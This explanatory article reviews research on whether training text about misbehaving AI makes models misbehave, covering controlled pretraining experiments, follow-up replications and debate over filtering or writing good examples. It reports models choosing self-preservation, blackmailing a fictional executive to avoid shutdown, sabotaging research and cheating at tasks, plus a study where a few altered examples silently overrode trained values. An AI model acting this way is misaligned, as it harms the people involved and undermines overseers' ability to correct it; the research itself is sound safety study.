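*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reported the first controlled test. It compared four models that had the same design and differed only in what their training text said about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most documents about AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a tempting choice. The AI misbehaves in one model's documents and behaves well in the other's. Other AI models wrote these documents in the style of research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries.

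Tice and colleagues then gave each model thousands of imaginary situations, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly make it faithful to the AI's own. The first set of 2,671 questions covered the same situations as the invented documents. The second set of 1,503 came from a textbook, and the researchers wrote no documents to match it. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. The last row is for an extra model that was trained on the documents about misbehaving AI only in the final 1% of its pretraining.

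| Text about AI | First set | Second set | First set, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misbehaving AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Misbehaving AI added at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% |

Adding good examples produced by far the largest improvement, which carried over to the second set of questions. The first set was an easy test for this model because it had trained on about 2,800 documents for each question. The second set is a fairer test, though it covers similar subjects, such as deception and seeking power.

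Adding bad examples throughout training had a much weaker effect. It raised the share of misaligned answers on the first set from the ordinary model's 45% to 51%, and made no difference on the second. Each question has only two answers, so random guessing would give about 50%. Both scores are close to that, and 51% looks more like guessing than a settled habit of misbehaving. The researchers had the resources to train each model only once, so they cannot say how much the scores would vary between runs. After post-training, the model with the bad examples did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model familiar with bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

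More worryingly, the model in the last row of the table, which had the bad examples at the end, chose the misaligned action far more often than chance on both sets, and stayed worse than the ordinary model after post-training. It was trained on only about a tenth as many of these documents as the model that had them throughout. So text about misbehaving AI can do lasting damage to a small model if it is concentrated late in training. Science fiction does not normally reach a model that way, because it is scattered through an enormous amount of other text.

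The filtered model is the best evidence of how people's existing writing influences AI, since the researchers removed existing text instead of adding invented text. Filtering reduced misaligned answers from 45% to 31%. But the filter was crude. It removed any document that mentioned OpenAI, large language models, or HAL 9000 or Skynet, the murderous computers of *2001* and the *Terminator* films. It also removed documents that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills" or "dangerous". In all, it removed about 9% of the pretraining text. The examples Tice and colleagues print include a news report on a public meeting about military ethics and a podcast transcript mostly advertising a networking course. The improvement could therefore come from removing fiction, news, research papers or forum posts, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

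Tice and colleagues tested hopeful fiction separately, using old novels rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, and a larger collection of new stories about a virtuous being. Both worked much less well than the documents about AIs facing hard choices. The researchers point out that much of a story's text is about scenery, plot and other characters, and that a small model may not connect a story about a raft on the Mississippi with a decision about being shut down.

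### Why Claude blackmailed Kyle

In a 2025 Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4 managed the email of a fictional company, Summit Bridge. It learned from the messages that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Claude blackmailed him in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so just as often, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

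The researchers designed the situation to produce this sort of result. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* explains that they left the models no other way to achieve their goals, and that models usually preferred an ethical way when they had one. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. The percentages show what the models could do under pressure, but don't indicate how often an office assistant will blackmail someone.

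In May 2026, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues reported in *Teaching Claude Why* what Anthropic had since learned about the cause. They had begun with three hypotheses. The training meant to make Claude behave well might have accidentally rewarded blackmail. Another part of its training, such as the part that teaches it skills, might have produced the behavior as a side effect. Or the safety training might have failed to cover some situations, so that Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

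Kutasov and colleagues now think the third hypothesis is mostly right. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, with no examples of the model using tools such as email on its own. Better safety training reduced the misbehaviour, and further practice did not bring it back, which counts against the first two hypotheses. They think Claude took the test as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and continued it as an AI in such a story would.

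They checked this by changing the AI's name in another test, which gives the model a chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a different, randomly chosen name. Safety training had apparently tied good behaviour partly to the character called Claude. But the model still misbehaved quite often under its own name, so the name explains only part of the problem.

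If pretraining gave Claude low expectations of AIs, better examples might raise them. Claude's constitution, written by Anthropic, describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Kutasov and colleagues trained experimental models on documents about the constitution and on openly fictional stories about AIs that live up to it. The stories did not mention blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. They described the AI's reasons and inner life, including how it sets boundaries and copes with criticism of itself. The best mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding the stories reduced misbehaviour to between a third and three-quarters of its level with the constitution documents alone.

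Other methods worked at least as well without any stories. Averaged over three tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on thousands of similar scenarios in which the assistant did the right thing lowered this only to 15%, but when the assistant also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A far smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advises someone facing an ethical dilemma, did better still. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour works better than just showing it the behaviour.

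### What the headlines added

The Next Web reported in a headline that Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories. Two days later, Ars Technica published *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). Anthropic's public statement, as quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, was broader. The company blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", and added that its later training "wasn't making it worse" but was not making it better either. Euronews (2026) told readers that fictional stories were the cause, then immediately quoted the same phrase about internet text.

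The link to fiction that journalists reported comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who write that Claude "most likely learned" its expectations of AI from science fiction. This is a guess, and none of their experiments tests it. Testing it would require training one model with science fiction and another without it, while keeping the news, research papers and forum posts about AI in both. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

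The success of the good stories does not prove that bad ones caused the blackmail, since advice about other people's dilemmas also worked. The plot of the blackmail test is also not especially typical of stories about AI. HAL, for example, kills astronauts but does not blackmail them. Human characters in thrillers and soap operas often threaten to expose affairs, and a model trained on millions of stories about people may have learned blackmail from those.

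The headlines also leave out the role of training, the half of the explanation that Anthropic could do most about. Models built from the same internet text behaved well in ordinary conversation because their training had covered conversation. The Next Web says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test. That result is more impressive for Claude Opus 4.5 than for Haiku 4.5, because only Haiku 4.5 was trained on scenarios like those in the test.

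### Attempts to repeat the results

OpenAI had already tried Tice and colleagues' method on a larger model, similar to its o4-mini. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes three versions of the model. After pretraining, one trained on 230,000 of the invented documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. OpenAI then trained all three to reason through mathematics and programming problems, but gave them no safety training.

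On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. On more realistic tests, the differences mostly disappeared. In conversation, the models trained on good and bad documents usually scored about the same, and on some tests both did clearly better than the model trained on neither. When the models carried out tasks, all three scored about the same on average. OpenAI suggests that any text about the subject may make a model more sensitive to it, whether the AI in the text behaves well or badly.

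There were two exceptions in the conversation tests. In a blackmail test, the model trained on good documents behaved better than the one trained on bad documents, which fits Anthropic's results. In a test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on bad documents did better. OpenAI's findings also suggest that Anthropic could test models trained on stories about wicked AIs. Kutasov and colleagues compared models trained on good stories with models that had no extra stories, so it is hard to know how much of the benefit came from the goodness of the characters.

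Other work in 2026 supports the general idea that what a model is trained on early affects what it learns later. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical safety training could end up with different values, depending on which documents about those values they had trained on beforehand. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026) tried a similar method on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and found that training on example conversations instilled positive traits that held up even in unfamiliar situations.

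The most sceptical results came in September. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading ships. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on many documents about clerks who follow a fair-minded charter, and then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the cheapest choice favoured the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour the cheaper crew over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter as readily as before.

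Baines and colleagues used rules about shipping, not stories about evil machines, and ran most versions of the experiment only once. If their result holds more widely, a little well-chosen training may be enough to override whatever a model has absorbed from the *Terminator* films, but a few badly chosen examples may override the good stories just as easily. In that case, developers might not notice, because the model's answers would still sound right.

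### Stories as causes

The metaphor view holds that stories are no evidence about real machines. Self-fulfilling misalignment is compatible with that view because it concerns what stories cause. A story can help bring about what it depicts even if nobody intended it as a forecast or had any reason to think it probable.

This makes AI unlike the other technologies that people have compared to Frankenstein's monster. Calling a tomato "Frankenfood" may change what shoppers buy but doesn't change the tomato itself, whereas a language model may train on the articles that call it a monster. A novel, a research paper and a newspaper warning can all supply the same example of an AI that resists being switched off, whatever their authors intended.

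In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton gave the standard example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail makes its customers rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. The customers have to believe the rumour, but a model may not need to believe a story in any comparable sense, since pretraining teaches it to predict fiction in the same way as fact. Research by Stewart Slocum and colleagues in 2025, cited by a commenter replying to *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, found that how reliable a document's source appeared made little difference to how well a model absorbed its contents.

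Shelley's creature also looks for itself in a story. It reads *Paradise Lost* "as a true history" and compares itself first to Adam, then decides that Satan is "the fitter emblem" of its condition. It settles on Satan because it envies the cottagers, whose happiness it watches through a gap in the wall, so its situation, rather than Milton's poem, determines which character it picks.

Some people think imitation does not explain AI misbehaviour at all. A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article argued that machines in novels resist being switched off for the same reason real ones would, the reason Russell gave for his coffee-fetching robot. On that view, removing the novels from the training data would not help, because a sufficiently capable system would work out the same strategy without them.

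The two explanations may be right about different systems. Tice and colleagues' models were too small to plan anything, so imitation more likely explains their answers. But imitation is a poor explanation for the break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests, since few films are about a machine too eager to finish an assignment.

### Should writers or developers respond?

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about an AI that deceives its makers. Tice and colleagues took the question about designing a successor from it. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the group responds to people who say it should stop writing such scenarios. It thinks post-training matters much more than pretraining. For example, Claude shares its developers' interest in animal welfare, although most text on the internet doesn't reflect it. The group also cites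 an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude on fake documents saying that Claude cheats at tasks. The model did cheat more, but ordinary post-training removed most of the effect.

Its practical arguments are stronger. One more story is "a drop in the ocean" among all the text that models train on, and it may do good by getting people to think about the future. If experiments do show a problem, developers can clean their data, which is far easier than persuading everyone to stop discussing AI. If bad stories can make a model worse, good ones should be able to make it better. And anyone who switches on a superintelligent machine and has to hope that nobody wrote the wrong story has already failed. The group compares this to being locked in a self-driving car that chooses its destination from everything humans have written, and begging people not to mention Death Valley.

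Others want writers to take precautions. One reader commenting on Turner's post said that people who discuss misaligned AI online have a duty to keep the text away from the programs that collect training data, though another doubted that self-censorship could matter among trillions of words. Turner himself asked AI companies, not writers, to act.

Developers are much better placed to respond than novelists, because they choose the training text, can test its effects, and can correct a mistake in the next model. Silence would also harm people, who need to be able to discuss what might go wrong. The case for precautions is strongest for researchers who publish transcripts in which a named model misbehaves, because a later version of that model may identify with it, as Claude 4 seems to have done. These researchers can add a standard marker that lets developers exclude the transcripts from training,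 which takes very little effort and leaves the text intact for human readers.

Transformer lists three options for developers: filtering out text about misbehaving AI, labelling it as bad so that the model learns to recognise it without following it, or adding text about AIs that behave well. According to Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, filtering could also keep models from seeing detailed descriptions of the methods people use to catch them misbehaving. But a filter as broad as Tice and colleagues' would also remove a lot of harmless knowledge, and in their tests adding good examples worked much better than filtering.

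*Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that stories meant to set a good example also carry a risk. Capable models, according to the post, will recognise the stories as fabricated because nothing else in their training text refers to them, and may come to distrust the people who made them up. The reply that cites Slocum's research proposes that developers tell the model the stories are invented and explain why they wrote them. Kutasov and colleagues' stories were plainly fictional and still reduced the blackmail.
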